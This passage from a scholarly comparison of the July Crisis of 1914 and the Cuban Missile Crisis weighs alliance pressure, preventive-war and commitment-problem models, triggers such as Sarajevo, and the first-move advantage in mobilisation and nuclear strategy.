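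West Berlin was probably the most dangerous American commitment. The city lay deep inside East Germany, surrounded by Soviet and East German forces so strong that Western plans for its defence relied on nuclear weapons. In 1961 Kennedy had promised to treat an attack on West Berlin as an attack on the whole alliance. When he learned of the missiles in Cuba, he and others at first suspected that Khrushchev meant to trade them for a Western withdrawal from the city. Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis, so Kennedy did not have to decide whether to keep his promise.

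Castro came closest to being the reckless ally. Convinced that the Americans were about to invade Cuba, he went to the Soviet embassy and dictated a letter to Khrushchev, dated 26 October. He argued that if they did invade, the Soviet Union should remove the American danger forever with a full-scale nuclear strike. The ambassador asked whether he meant the Soviet Union should fire first. Castro did not want to say so directly, but Khrushchev read the letter that way.

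The letter had the opposite of its intended effect. It alarmed Khrushchev and made him more determined to settle. He later told the ambassador that it had "played a role" in his accepting Kennedy's terms. But the letter was not his main reason, because he had already sent Kennedy both of his offers when advance word of it reached Moscow on the afternoon of 27 October.

The superpowers settled the crisis without giving Cuba or Turkey a say. Khrushchev had publicly demanded the removal of the Jupiters in a broadcast on Radio Moscow, so the Turks knew about it. Most members of ExComm wanted to ignore the demand, and Kennedy's formal reply did not mention it. Through his brother, Kennedy privately promised the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would be withdrawn in four or five months. He told only a few advisers about the promise, after ExComm broke up at 7.45 on the evening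 of 27 October, and swore them to secrecy.

American leaders kept the missile trade secret largely because they cared what their allies thought. The United States had put the missiles in Europe to convince its allies that it would take risks to defend them. A public trade would have suggested that it would give up an ally's weapons, under threat and without asking that ally, to make itself safer. It would also have helped Kennedy's critics at home. The secrecy hurt Khrushchev because he could not boast about what he had won.

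### Was the pressure the same?

Alliances put pressure on governments in both crises, but much less in 1962. Germany, France and Russia each believed that losing a major ally might leave them at the mercy of their enemies. Neither Turkey nor Cuba mattered that much to a superpower. The United States could bargain away missiles in Turkey, and the Soviet Union could remove its own from Cuba against Castro's wishes, without endangering its survival. Critics of structural explanations therefore can't treat alliances as constant across the two crises. Waltz's theory predicts this contrast, which counts in its favour. He developed the theory after 1962, but the Suez crisis gives it some support from a separate case.

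It is harder to say how much the number of great powers contributed. Between 1914 and 1962 L fell, but W rose enormously, because a general war would now be nuclear. Either change could have made governments less willing to follow their allies. Suez cannot separate their effects, because it also happened in the nuclear age. The same is true of the rest of the Cold War, which is the main evidence that two-power systems are safer.

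Russia's support for Serbia is also hard for Waltz's theory to explain, because Serbia was a small state that Russia did not need to survive. Russian leaders wanted to protect their influence in the Balkans, and they feared that Russia would lose its standing as a great power if it retreated again, as it had in 1909. Serbia's position was much closer to Cuba's than to Austria-Hungary's, yet Russia went to war and the Soviet Union did not. One likely reason is that Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba if the missiles were removed, whereas Austria-Hungary rejected a Serbian reply that conceded nearly everything.

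Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, argues that chain-gang theory is logically flawed and that 1914 is not an example of chain-ganging causing a war. Christensen and Snyder (2011), in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*, reply that they never tried to explain why wars begin, only why European wars spread across the continent. On that narrower reading, the theory helps explain why an Austrian attack on Serbia brought in France, but it cannot explain why Austria-Hungary attacked. It also explains little about 1962, when there was no war to spread.

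Leaders in Vienna and Berlin had some room to choose. Austria-Hungary could have accepted the Serbian reply, or stopped at Belgrade. Germany could have refused to give the blank cheque, or attached conditions to it. The historian Luigi Albertini thought Germany would very likely have restrained Austria-Hungary if Grey had given his warning by the afternoon of 27 July.

Levy agrees that a warning before the ultimatum would have averted war, at least for a time, though he thinks the leaders had few options. He argues that German and Austro-Hungarian leaders preferred a local war to a negotiated settlement, and would have preferred even a continental war to a settlement as long as Britain stayed out. Fear for an ally explains only part of that preference, because German leaders also thought a war with Russia would be harder to win later.

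## Shifting power, and why war came in 1914 and not earlier

A government that expects to grow weaker may decide to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this preventive war. It differs from pre-emption, in which a state attacks because it believes the opponent is about to attack. The German general staff was worried about the army Russia would have in 1917, and was not expecting a Russian invasion in the summer of 1914.

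Fear of decline alone does not explain a war. War is destructive, so two governments that foresee the likely result should both prefer a bargain that gives each roughly what it would get by fighting. A rising state has particular reason to be generous because it needs time to grow. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon explained that the bargain can still fail because of a commitment problem, in which the rising state cannot credibly promise to stay generous once it is strong.

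### A treaty the rising state would break

Suppose a declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.4 from next year on, when its rival will have finished arming. The winner permanently keeps whatever is in dispute, and each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the disputed prize's value by fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the prize's value to the declining state.

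To avoid the war, the rival could give up everything this year. From next year it could get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 by fighting, so it would never leave the declining state more than the other 0.5. If each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before, this year has a tenth of the total weight and all the later years together have nine tenths. The best possible peace is then worth, on average,

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

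That is less than 0.6, so the declining state attacks.

Both sides do worse this way than they would under a permanent split of 0.65 to 0.35, which would give the declining state more than the 0.6 it expects from war and the rival more than the 0.2 it expects from fighting this year. Both would sign a treaty on those terms, but the declining state knows that the rival could get 0.5 next year by breaking it.

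The result depends heavily on the cost of war. Let p₁ be the declining state's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance later, c the cost and d the discount factor of 0.9. War is better than every possible peace when

p₁ − c > (1 − d) + d(p₂ + c).

With the figures above, this holds only if c is below about 0.13. If war costs half the stake, fighting now is worth only 0.2. The rival would get 0.1 by fighting later, so it might leave the declining state as much as 0.9, and the best peace averages 0.91. The declining state prefers peace if it expects to get even slightly more than a ninth of the stake in later years. If it expects to lose everything later, it will still fight.

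The timing of the decline also matters. If the rival needs several years to arm, it can avoid war in each of the early years by leaving the declining state 0.6 of the stake. Both sides prefer this to fighting at once, and war comes in the last year before the balance of power shifts. A state can therefore pass up several good opportunities to attack and still attack in the end, even if its aims never change.

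### Germany and the Russian army of 1917

Russian rearmament and railway building threatened Germany's plan to attack France first, as Lebow describes in a chapter of the book edited by Goertz and Levy. The German general staff expected that by 1916 or 1917 the Russians would mobilise so quickly that Germany could no longer beat its two enemies one after the other. France had helped pay for the railways in the hope that a stronger Russia would make Germany more cautious, but this gave German generals a reason to fight soon.

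Russia had no obvious alternative to offer Germany. It could have promised never to use its new railways for an attack, but in 1917 it would still have had both the railways and its alliance with France.

Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had pressed for war almost since he took the post in 1906. The motives of the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, are harder to establish. According to Lebow, most historians of Germany now agree, partly on the evidence of his assistant Kurt Riezler's diary, that the chancellor did not set out to provoke a European war. He risked one because he thought it would come sooner or later and that Germany's chances were getting worse every year.

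Much of the case for war in 1914 depended on the belief that war was coming anyway. Anyone who believed this no longer saw peace as an option. In the example, the choice would be between a war worth 0.6 now and a war worth 0.3 later, whatever the rival offered. Lebow doubts that the belief was true. He suggests that if Germany had reached 1917 at peace, its leaders might have found France and Russia as reluctant to attack as Germany had been during its own years of advantage.

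German leaders also had to think that the losses from war would be bearable. In the example, their assumption that Britain would stay out at first means a low c. Yet Bethmann Hollweg predicted that a European war would bring down more thrones than it propped up, and he hoped for a diplomatic victory that would separate Russia from France. A purely preventive explanation fits Moltke better than it fits the chancellor, who gambled on getting most of the benefit without the war.

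Austria-Hungary was also declining, which was one of Berchtold's reasons for refusing to stop at Belgrade. But the Austrian decision for war was poorly calculated. Lebow points out that the army had no suitable plan for fighting both Serbia and Russia at once. The leaders in Vienna were fighting to preserve their independence, yet they knew that a long war would make them dependent on Germany. Lebow thinks emotion explains more of the decision than strategy does.

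### The American lead in 1962

The United States had a larger military advantage in 1962 than Germany had in 1914. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kahan and Long, 1972) describes how the American advantage arose. Kennedy took office believing that the Soviet Union might be ahead in missiles. He tripled the rate at which the United States built Polaris submarines, which carried nuclear missiles, and doubled its capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. His administration continued this programme after it became clear that the "missile gap" was a myth. The Soviet Union had few intercontinental missiles, and they stood at unprotected sites that the Americans could locate.

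Soviet leaders could see that they were falling behind, and some American statements frightened them. Early in 1962 Kennedy said that in some circumstances the United States must be ready to use nuclear weapons first. In June his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that in a nuclear war American forces would aim at military targets and spare cities. A country planning to destroy its opponent's missiles in a surprise attack would choose the same targets. The Soviet defence minister had already accused the United States of preparing such an attack.

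The Soviet Union tried to reverse its decline. Building enough intercontinental missiles to catch up would have been enormously expensive, and the existing models were slow to launch and easy to destroy. Medium-range missiles were cheaper, and the Soviet Union already had many of them aimed at western Europe. Kahan and Long argue that it moved some to Cuba mainly because this was a quick and cheap way to catch up, whereas Morgan considers the defence of Cuba an equally important motive.

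The American lead in numbers was still growing when the crisis began, but its military value would last only until the Soviet Union had enough missiles that could survive an attack. By the end of the decade the two countries had about the same number of land-based intercontinental missiles. Someone who applied Moltke's reasoning to Washington in October 1962 would have seen a temporary advantage and an excellent pretext for using it. The Joint Chiefs wanted to strike Cuba to destroy the missiles before they were all ready, which would have been preventive in a narrow sense, but Kennedy rejected even that.

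The formula gives two reasons for restraint, and both applied. First, the harm to the United States from a nuclear war could have far outweighed anything it stood to gain, even if it destroyed most of the Soviet missiles first. Second, the expected decline was shallow. Kahan and Long note that American submarines and protected missiles would have survived an attack from Cuba, so the United States could still have retaliated. McNamara said privately that "a missile is a missile", wherever it was launched from. Kennedy worried more about appearances, and said later that the deployment would have changed the balance of power politically. Because both reasons were strong, the case cannot show which mattered more.

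Khrushchev could also undo the shift in power by shipping the missiles home, and American aircraft could confirm it by photographing the empty sites and the departing ships. This removed most of the commitment problem, and Russia could have made no comparable gesture in 1914. Castro still faced a commitment problem, because Kennedy had promised not to invade Cuba but the United States would remain strong enough to do so at any time.

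### Copeland's theory of decline

Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* tries to explain both crises by expected decline. It argues that great powers start major wars mainly when they are militarily strong and expect a deep decline that they cannot stop by other means. It extends this argument to Cold War crises. A state that fears decline but would lose too much in a war may take a harder line and accept more risk, hoping to stop the decline without fighting. Both the Soviet deployment and the blockade fit this pattern.

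In Copeland's account, Germany chose war in 1914 much more deliberately than in most others. As the political scientist William Thompson summarises it in his chapter of Goertz and Levy's book, German leaders in the first decade of the century considered their country militarily dominant but expected it to lose that position to Russia by 1916 or 1917. They relied on crisis diplomacy until 1912, when they concluded that they needed a preventive war. They might have started it that year, but they delayed to improve their naval position against Britain.

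A strength of the theory is that it explains both a war and a peaceful settlement with one mechanism. It attributes the different outcomes to how destructive war would be and what alternatives there were. Its account of 1914 is probably too strong. A chancellor who had been waiting since 1912 for his chance would hardly have tried to restrain Austria-Hungary on 30 July, unless, as Copeland believes, he was pretending. Thompson adds that the theory depends on Russia having been the Germans' chief concern, which historians still dispute.

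Lebow objects more generally that theories of this kind allow a declining state to respond in several ways, and that the choice among them depends on things other than power. Both superpowers had reasons to fear decline in 1962 and chose something short of war, while Germany feared decline in 1912 and chose diplomacy. A theory that cannot predict how each state will respond explains why leaders were willing to take risks, but not which risks they took.

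### Three earlier crises

Anyone who attributes the war to the structure of Europe also has to explain why it began in 1914. Mulligan, in *First World War*, asks why, if the international system was so militarised, a general European war did not break out much earlier. The great powers of Europe had been at peace with one another for more than forty years, despite three serious crises in the last six.

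| | Bosnia, 1908–1909 | Agadir, 1911 | Balkan Wars, 1912–1913 | July 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia; Serbia and Russia objected | Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco to challenge French control | Serbia and its allies took most of the Ottoman land in Europe | Austria-Hungary held Serbia responsible for the archduke's murder |
| Germany's part | Pressed Russia to accept the annexation | A direct party to the dispute | Favoured a diplomatic settlement | Urged Austria-Hungary to act quickly |
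| Russia's part | Gave way | Gave France little support | Backed Serbia but accepted a compromise | Mobilised |
| Result | Serbia and Russia accepted the annexation | Germany recognised French control in return for land in central Africa | Serbia gave up its claim to an Adriatic port | General war |

These crises make a much better comparison with July 1914 than the missile crisis does. Europe had the same six great powers and nearly the same alliances, and nobody had nuclear weapons. Many of the same people were in office. Wilhelm II, Franz Joseph and Nicholas II reigned throughout, and by 1908 Grey was British foreign secretary and Moltke headed the German general staff. Bethmann Hollweg became chancellor in July 1909, soon after the Bosnian crisis ended.

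The alliances, the distrust and the German plan to attack France first were all present in the earlier crises, which did not lead to a general war, so they were not enough to cause one on their own. They may still have been necessary.

The earlier crises are also strong evidence against the idea that Europe was constantly on the edge of war. If each of the four crises had an 80 per cent chance of producing a general war, the probability of three crises without one followed by a war would be 0.2³ × 0.8, or about 0.006. If the chance was 25 per cent each time, the probability would be about 0.105, some sixteen times higher. A structural theorist can fit the record better by supposing that the danger grew. With a 10 per cent chance of war in each of the first two crises, 30 per cent in the third and 80 per cent in the last, the probability of the actual sequence is 0.45. But these numbers were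 chosen to fit the outcome, so the theorist needs independent evidence that something changed.

Levy, who compared the July Crisis with its precursors in a 2021 study with Mulligan, argues in an earlier chapter that the German incentive for preventive war was probably the most important change since the earlier crises. Soldiers had recommended such a war for decades, but Bismarck and his successors had always refused. The argument became harder to resist as Germany neared the point when it could no longer count on winning a two-front war.

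Russia had also changed. It was still recovering from its defeat by Japan and the revolution of 1905 when Germany made it back down over Bosnia in 1909. Afterwards its leaders resolved not to retreat again, and Lebow thinks that changes in the Russian cabinet in 1914 made them firmer still. The German leaders did not understand this and expected Russia to stand aside again in 1914. Frank Zagare's account of why Russia gave way over Bosnia also relies on what each side believed.

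Austria-Hungary's position in the Balkans had deteriorated too. Italy attacked the Ottoman Empire in 1911, and the Balkan states took advantage of its weakness to attack it the following year. Serbia came out of the fighting much larger, and Romania, which had a secret alliance with Austria-Hungary, seemed likely to abandon it. Lebow counts three times when Austria-Hungary considered war with Serbia and decided against it: December 1912, spring 1913 and October 1913. Its leaders chose war in 1914, after Archduke Franz Ferdinand had been assassinated and with Germany encouraging them.

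Because several things changed together, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Each crisis also changed the conditions for the next, so the crises cannot be treated as independent cases. Governments that had made concessions to keep the peace were less inclined to do so again, and Russia's retreat in 1909 made it less willing to retreat in 1914. The Balkan Wars created the larger Serbia that Austria-Hungary wanted to crush.

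A purely preventive explanation has trouble accounting for Germany's restraint in 1905. During that year's dispute over Morocco, Russia was at war with Japan and could have done little to help France. Germany would never have a better opportunity for war, but its chancellor rejected the army's advice to take it. The timing argument partly explains this, because a state may reasonably enjoy peace until shortly before its advantage disappears. But the state would have to foresee its decline, and in 1905 nobody could have known how quickly Russia would recover.

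### Would another spark have started the war?

If the danger of war was rising, something else might soon have started one even without the murder in Sarajevo. The chapters in Goertz and Levy's book differ on this, though all treat the murder as part of the chain of events that led to war.

People can agree on the causes of an event and still disagree about which was important. The editors give the example of a smoker who lights a cigarette in a house with a gas leak and causes an explosion. People blame the leak, because he has lit thousands of cigarettes without harm. On an oil rig, where gas is often present, they would blame the cigarette. Of two necessary causes, we usually treat the rarer one as more important. The dispute over Sarajevo is therefore largely about how often conditions in Europe made a major war possible and how often events occurred that could trigger one.

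Paul Schroeder thinks war was almost unavoidable. He asks what could have kept the peace, rather than the usual question of what caused the war, and concludes that leaders who followed the accepted rules of great-power politics could hardly have done everything peace required. In other work, which Thompson summarises, Schroeder traces the breakdown to Austria-Hungary, Germany and Russia. They had mostly avoided fighting one another as long as none tried to shut another out of a region by force. In his view, that restraint failed after the Bosnian crisis, when Russia began to seek Austria-Hungary's elimination. He compares the years before 1914 to a suspension bridge whose swaying reinforced itself until the bridge collapsed. On this view, the same instability produced both the murder and the war.

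Thompson emphasises the links between rivalries. He lists 38 pairs of states that were strategic rivals in 1913 and finds that 15 of these rivalries played a part in the events that led to the war. A clash between two rivals could draw in the rivals and allies of each and grow into a wider war, even if nobody intended one.

He also tries to measure the danger by averaging four indicators for each five-year period from 1815: repeated disputes between rivals, the division of the great powers into two blocs, Britain's economic decline, and the share of Europe's soldiers held by the leading continental power. The average stayed mostly between 0.2 and 0.35 until the 1890s. It was 0.47 in 1905–1909 and 0.67 in 1910–1913, the highest figure in the series.

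The last jump is less impressive than it looks, because about 70 per cent of it comes from the dispute indicator, which more than doubled in the years of the Balkan Wars. The indicator for the two blocs did not change, which agrees with the comparison of the crises. Thompson's figures show that disputes were becoming more frequent, but they cannot show how much more likely such disputes made a general war, because Europe had only one in the century they cover. Thompson is careful to write only that something else might have led to the same outcome without Sarajevo.

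Lebow thinks it probably would not have. He attributes the war to three largely separate developments: Germany's fear of a war on two fronts, the threats to Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, and Russia's combination of humiliation abroad and unrest at home. These coincided for about two years. If the Austrian and German problems had become acute two years apart, either Austria-Hungary would have been less determined to destroy Serbia or Germany would have been less willing to help.

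He also argues that an ordinary incident would not have been enough. The murder offended two emperors, convinced the Austrian leaders that a mild response would invite more attacks, and removed the most influential opponent of war in Vienna. It may have persuaded Bethmann Hollweg to accept the risk. It allowed him and Wilhelm to approach war by small steps, telling themselves first that it was unlikely and later that Russia was to blame. It also made it possible for the chancellor to win over the Social Democrats, the largest party of the German working class, whose support he considered indispensable. In February 1913 Moltke himself had discouraged Conrad from attacking Serbia, because the German public would not support a war that Austria-Hungary had provoked against an opponent who seemed willing to compromise.

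The murder could easily have failed. One of Princip's accomplices had thrown a bomb at the archduke's car that morning and missed. Franz Ferdinand went on to the city hall and then set out to visit an officer wounded by the bomb. His driver followed the cars in front into the wrong street, was told to back up, and stopped within a few feet of Princip.

Lebow thinks the danger might have passed if the archduke had lived. By 1917 the German army would have had to give up its plan for beating France and Russia in turn, and a defensive plan would have given it less reason to start a war. Franz Joseph died in 1916, and the archduke, his nephew, would have succeeded him and picked a quarrel with the Hungarians, keeping the empire busy at home. Russia might have had a revolution. Each of these is plausible, though Lebow admits that one can also imagine developments that would have made matters worse.

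The disagreement with Thompson is about how often a suitable trigger was likely to appear. If the window had stayed open for three more years and a suitable trigger had a 10 per cent chance of appearing in each year, the chance of at least one would have been 27 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance each year, it would have been 88 per cent. Crises were common, but none of the three between 1908 and 1913 started a general war, which suggests that suitable triggers were rarer than crises, at least until the last year or two.

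Levy accepts most of Lebow's analysis but rejects the idea that war would have become less likely. Moltke and other German leaders also believed that their advantage would be gone by 1917, and Levy argues that they would therefore have found another opportunity while they still could. If he is right, the rate at which suitable triggers appear is not fixed, because a government that wants one will look harder as time runs out. McGeorge Bundy, who sat on ExComm in 1962, for example, used a Vietcong attack on American barracks at Pleiku in 1965 to argue for bombing North Vietnam. He later said he had thought of such incidents as streetcars, because he could count on another one coming along.

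Suitable triggers for war may not have been so frequent in Europe. A German government that wanted the Social Democrats on its side needed a quarrel in which Russia looked like the aggressor, and it could not easily arrange one alone. It also needed Austria-Hungary to be willing to fight. In June 1914, with the emperor's support, Berchtold was beginning a diplomatic campaign to restore Austria-Hungary's position in the Balkans, and according to Lebow there was no talk of war.

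The earlier crises support Lebow against the view that any trigger would have caused war. They are weaker evidence against Levy, because none of them took place so close to the date that the German generals feared. His prediction concerns the years from 1914 to 1917, and it cannot be tested because war began in 1914.

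## The advantage of moving first, and what nuclear weapons changed

German generals expected the Russian army to be stronger by 1917, which gave them a reason to want a war before then. In the last week of July 1914, soldiers in several capitals also worried about the next few days, because they believed that the side that mobilised or attacked first would gain a lead the other could not make up. When this first-move advantage is large, two governments that would both prefer peace can still end up at war, because fear of moving second can lead either one to attack first, which is called pre-emption.

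### When fear of an attack is enough

Suppose that war costs a government a if it strikes first and a larger amount, b, if the enemy does, while peace costs it nothing. If it puts the chance of an enemy attack at p, waiting costs it p × b on average, and striking costs it a for certain. It therefore attacks when

p > a/b.

If a is 40 and b is 60, the threshold is about 0.67, so the government attacks once it thinks an enemy attack is more than two-thirds likely. If a is 95 and b is 100, the threshold is 0.95, so the government attacks only if it is nearly certain that the enemy will. These numbers are illustrative. The first pair represents a war that the side moving first might win quickly, and the second represents a nuclear war that would ruin both sides whoever began it.

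Nuclear weapons discourage pre-emption only if enough of them would survive a first strike to be used in reply. A government that could destroy almost all of its enemy's weapons by surprise might put its losses at 10 if it struck first (a) and at 100 if the enemy did (b). It would then attack if it thought the risk of an enemy attack was just over 10 per cent, so the prospect of a terrible war doesn't by itself make the threshold high.

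Each government's fear also increases the other's. Suppose each thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to attack, and one calls up its reservists as a precaution. If this raises the second government's estimate to 70 per cent, it will attack if its threshold for attacking is 67 per cent but wait if its threshold is 95 per cent.

### Faith in the attack

In *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera attributes the low threshold in 1914 to Europeans' excessive faith in attack. He argues that rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage, as the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had all shown. Yet every European power adopted an offensive military doctrine between 1892 and 1913.

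Some of the reasoning was very poor. The French general Ferdinand Foch imagined two thousand men attacking one thousand, with every man firing once a minute, which gave the attackers an advantage of a thousand bullets a minute. With guns that fired ten times as fast, the advantage would be ten thousand, so Foch concluded that better firearms helped the attacker. But the ratio would still be two to one, and he ignored how much harder it is to hit men in a trench than men running towards it.

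Van Evera lists three things that determine how much a state can gain by moving first: how secretly it can mobilise or attack, how far this would shift the balance of forces, and how much territory the shift would allow it to take or hold. If any of these is zero, there is no advantage. Faith in the offensive inflated the expected territorial gain, because it made a small lead in numbers look like enough to conquer a province.

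European leaders talked as if days mattered. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, told his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. On 30 July Moltke urged Austria-Hungary to mobilise because "every hour of delay" made things worse. The Russian agriculture minister expected "certain catastrophe" if his country waited. But Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought Germany could mobilise two or three days after Russia and still finish first.

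Many of them also believed that an army could mobilise in secret. Austria-Hungary had done so near the Russian border in 1912 without Russian intelligence noticing. Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, thought Germany could quietly call up many of its reservists by sending them personal notices. He seems to have thought Russia could hide its own general mobilisation too, until the German ambassador appeared at his ministry with one of the red posters announcing it. But governments detected most of each other's secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and responded a day or two later. Van Evera estimates that a state could have gained at most two to four days by moving first.

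### Liège

Germany's mobilisation, unlike the others, included an attack. The Belgian fortress city of Liège controlled a railway junction that the German armies needed for their advance into France. They had to capture it with its bridges and tunnels intact, before the Belgians could fortify the gaps between the forts. But German mobilisation would cause Belgium to mobilise, which normally included strengthening Liège. Units of Germany's standing army therefore had to attack immediately, long before the reservists reached their starting positions.

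The general staff kept this plan so secret that Bethmann Hollweg did not know about it, and the Kaiser may not have known either. Germany had no plan for mobilising and then waiting while diplomats talked. The planners had seen no use for one, because Russia had more men but mobilised more slowly, so every week of waiting would have reduced Germany's lead.

Van Evera nevertheless concludes that the war was pre-emptive only "in some modest measure". He bases this on five actions: Russia's preparatory measures, its partial mobilisation, its general mobilisation, France's early preparations and the attack on Liège. The governments tried to conceal four of these, which suggests that they thought moving first was worthwhile. But Russia announced its partial mobilisation, and France put off full mobilisation so that Germany would look like the aggressor. They would probably not have done so if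 they had believed that a day's delay would lose them the war.

The German decision was also only partly pre-emptive. A fully mobilised Russia would ruin Germany's plan to defeat France first, and that was reason enough to go to war even if German leaders did not believe Russia was about to invade. This motive resembles the one for preventive war, except that Germany would lose its advantage within days instead of years.

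Van Evera's explanation is hard to classify as structural or not. The weapons of 1914 favoured defence, so the technology alone should have made governments less afraid of moving second. The danger came from the mistaken belief that the weapons favoured attack. But that belief was common among senior officers in Germany, France, Russia and Britain, so replacing Moltke with another general would probably not have corrected it. In that respect it worked much like a structural cause.

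### Did the plans make sense?

The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the plans were less foolish than Van Evera suggests. His article *1914 Revisited* (1986), as the blog Knowledge Should Be Free summarises it, points out that the German offensive avoided the French fortifications by going through Belgium and nearly captured Paris. Defence was easier than attack in 1914, but an attacker with a large enough advantage in numbers could still win.

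Sagan's main argument is that the powers needed offensive plans to protect their allies. Russia could not protect Serbia by guarding its own border and had to threaten to invade Austria-Hungary. France had to be able to attack Germany to help Russia, and Germany had to be able to attack Russia to help Austria-Hungary. Purely defensive plans would have made pre-emption less tempting but would also have left the weaker allies exposed. Sagan gives the example of France in the late 1930s, whose defensive strategy left it unable to help its allies in eastern Europe against Hitler.

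Van Evera concedes part of this, writing that if Russia had prepared only to defend itself, it would have left Austria-Hungary free to attack Serbia. The argument works less well for Germany, whose plan left Austria-Hungary to face much of the Russian army at first. A German plan to protect Austria-Hungary would have looked more like the one Moltke's uncle, the elder Moltke, drew up decades earlier, with a limited offensive against Russia and a defensive line facing France. Van Evera thinks such a plan might have confined the war to eastern Europe.

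If Sagan is right about France and Russia, better military judgment would not have removed the danger. Even if their generals had fully understood trenches and machine guns, they would still have needed offensive plans as long as their governments had distant allies to protect.

### Did leaders know what mobilisation meant?

Scholars also dispute whether the politicians understood what they were setting off. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Trachtenberg doubts the popular idea that military timetables took the decision away from the politicians. The Russian government agreed on 24 and 25 July to take extensive military measures short of mobilisation, and it tried to keep them secret. If Russian leaders had thought the measures harmless, they could have taken them openly.

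He also cites a Russian document of November 1912 that recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while preparations went ahead. On 30 July 1914 the French advised the Russians to say they were slowing their preparations but to continue them. Both governments knew that Germany, which planned to defeat France first, could not let Russia prepare for long without responding.

In Trachtenberg's view, diplomacy cannot be separated from the military moves, because governments make concessions mainly when they fear war. Each side therefore had a reason to let the danger grow and delay its own concessions. He is astonished by how little thought the continental governments gave to the terms of a possible settlement.

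Trachtenberg and Van Evera both rely on the secrecy of the Russian measures, Van Evera as a sign that the Russians wanted to move first and Trachtenberg as a sign that they knew the risk. They can both be right, because a leader may understand that mobilising could bring war and do it anyway because waiting looks more dangerous, which is what the threshold describes. Trachtenberg's evidence counts much more against an accidental war than against pre-emption.

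It also fits some decisions better than others. Sazonov seems to have believed, wrongly, that a partial mobilisation would not lead to a general war. When Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, its leaders had much less reason to expect peace. Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, argues that France and Russia mobilised because they expected war within days, and that focusing on the exact order of the mobilisations distracts from the fact that Germany wanted a continental war. If war was that close to certain, its probability would have exceeded even a threshold of 0.95, and we can explain Russia's decision without faith in the offensive.

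### The nuclear balance and the air strike

In October 1962 the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and long-range bombers. Kahan and Long point out that a Soviet first strike could still have killed tens of millions of Americans. An American first strike could have destroyed an appreciable part of the Soviet force, but nobody could guarantee that it would destroy all of it. The Soviet Union might also have fired some missiles on warning of an attack, and its medium-range missiles and bombers could reach western Europe. American superiority lowered a in the threshold, but not by enough to make striking first attractive.

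Kennedy immediately rejected the first use of nuclear weapons. His advisers instead debated a conventional air strike on Cuba. By 17 October the Joint Chiefs had drawn up five lists of targets. The shortest covered the missiles and nuclear storage sites and required 52 sorties (flights by single aircraft). The third list added bombers, fighters, anti-aircraft missiles, cruise missiles and missile boats, for 194 sorties in all. The longest covered every military target on the island and required 2,002.

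The purpose of such a strike would have been to remove the missiles before they were ready. It would not have been pre-emptive in the strict sense, because Kennedy did not expect Khrushchev to fire them. The danger was that some would survive and someone would use them. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (Kim and Martín, 2021) uses tapes and minutes of the ExComm meetings to trace how advisers' opinions changed as the intelligence did.

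| Meeting | Intelligence on the missiles | Advisers' views |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October, morning | One launch site, with no date for readiness | Open to force, but mostly cautious |
| 16 October, evening | 16 to 24 medium-range missiles, about two weeks from ready | Most favoured an air strike |
| 18 October | 16 to 24 missiles ready within a week, and signs of longer-range ones | Most favoured a strike, usually with some warning first |
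| 20 October | About eight missiles ready to fire | Divided between a blockade and a strike |

McNamara, the defence secretary, had insisted from the first meeting that the United States should attack only if the missiles were not yet operational. When the intelligence team reported on 20 October that some of them were, he switched from the air strike to the blockade. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, made the same change.

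A few working missiles mattered because even the largest strike was not certain to destroy everything, as General Maxwell Taylor, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, admitted. If, for illustration, each of eight missiles independently had a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance that at least one would survive is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent. At 95 per cent, it is still about 34 per cent. American intelligence had not found any nuclear warheads in Cuba but assumed that they were near the missiles.

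Kim and Martín conclude that the practical possibility of nuclear retaliation restrained Washington, rather than the mere existence of Soviet nuclear weapons. Those weapons could already reach American cities from Soviet territory, yet most advisers favoured an attack on 16 and 18 October. Kim and Martín argue that these advisers did not believe Moscow would start a nuclear war over Cuba. But McNamara feared that a local commander under attack might fire the missiles in Cuba without orders.

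McNamara's change of mind is good evidence for this, because he had stated his condition in advance. The evidence is weaker for the other advisers, who had also spent two more days discussing objections that had little to do with surviving missiles. George Ball, the under secretary of state, had compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, had warned that killing many Russians would force Khrushchev to respond. Even McNamara gave the danger of a general war as only one of four reasons for preferring the blockade. The others were the reaction of allies, the American tradition of not attacking by surprise, and the country's position as leader of the free world.

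Kennedy's advisers were also more evenly divided on 20 October than they would have been after a general retreat from the air strike. Kim and Martín list Rusk, McNamara, the ambassador to the United Nations and Kennedy's speechwriter as supporters of the blockade. On the other side were Taylor, McGeorge Bundy and the heads of the Treasury and the CIA. Bundy had heard the same report as McNamara but moved towards a strike because he thought decisive action might present the Soviet Union with an accomplished fact.

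### What leaders expected war to cost

Some Germans were certainly optimistic in 1914, though it may be too simple to say that leaders then expected a short, easy war and leaders in 1962 expected a catastrophe. The Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell, and the Bavarian envoy in Berlin reported that the general staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. French generals also expected to win a short war.

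Moltke was gloomier. Trachtenberg, drawing on the historian Stig Förster, notes that Moltke had warned that a war would exhaust the German people even if they won. Some general staff studies had found that the German army could not surround and destroy the French army as planned. Yet on the eve of war Germany was spending only about 3.5 per cent of its national income on its armed forces and had made few economic preparations for a long war.

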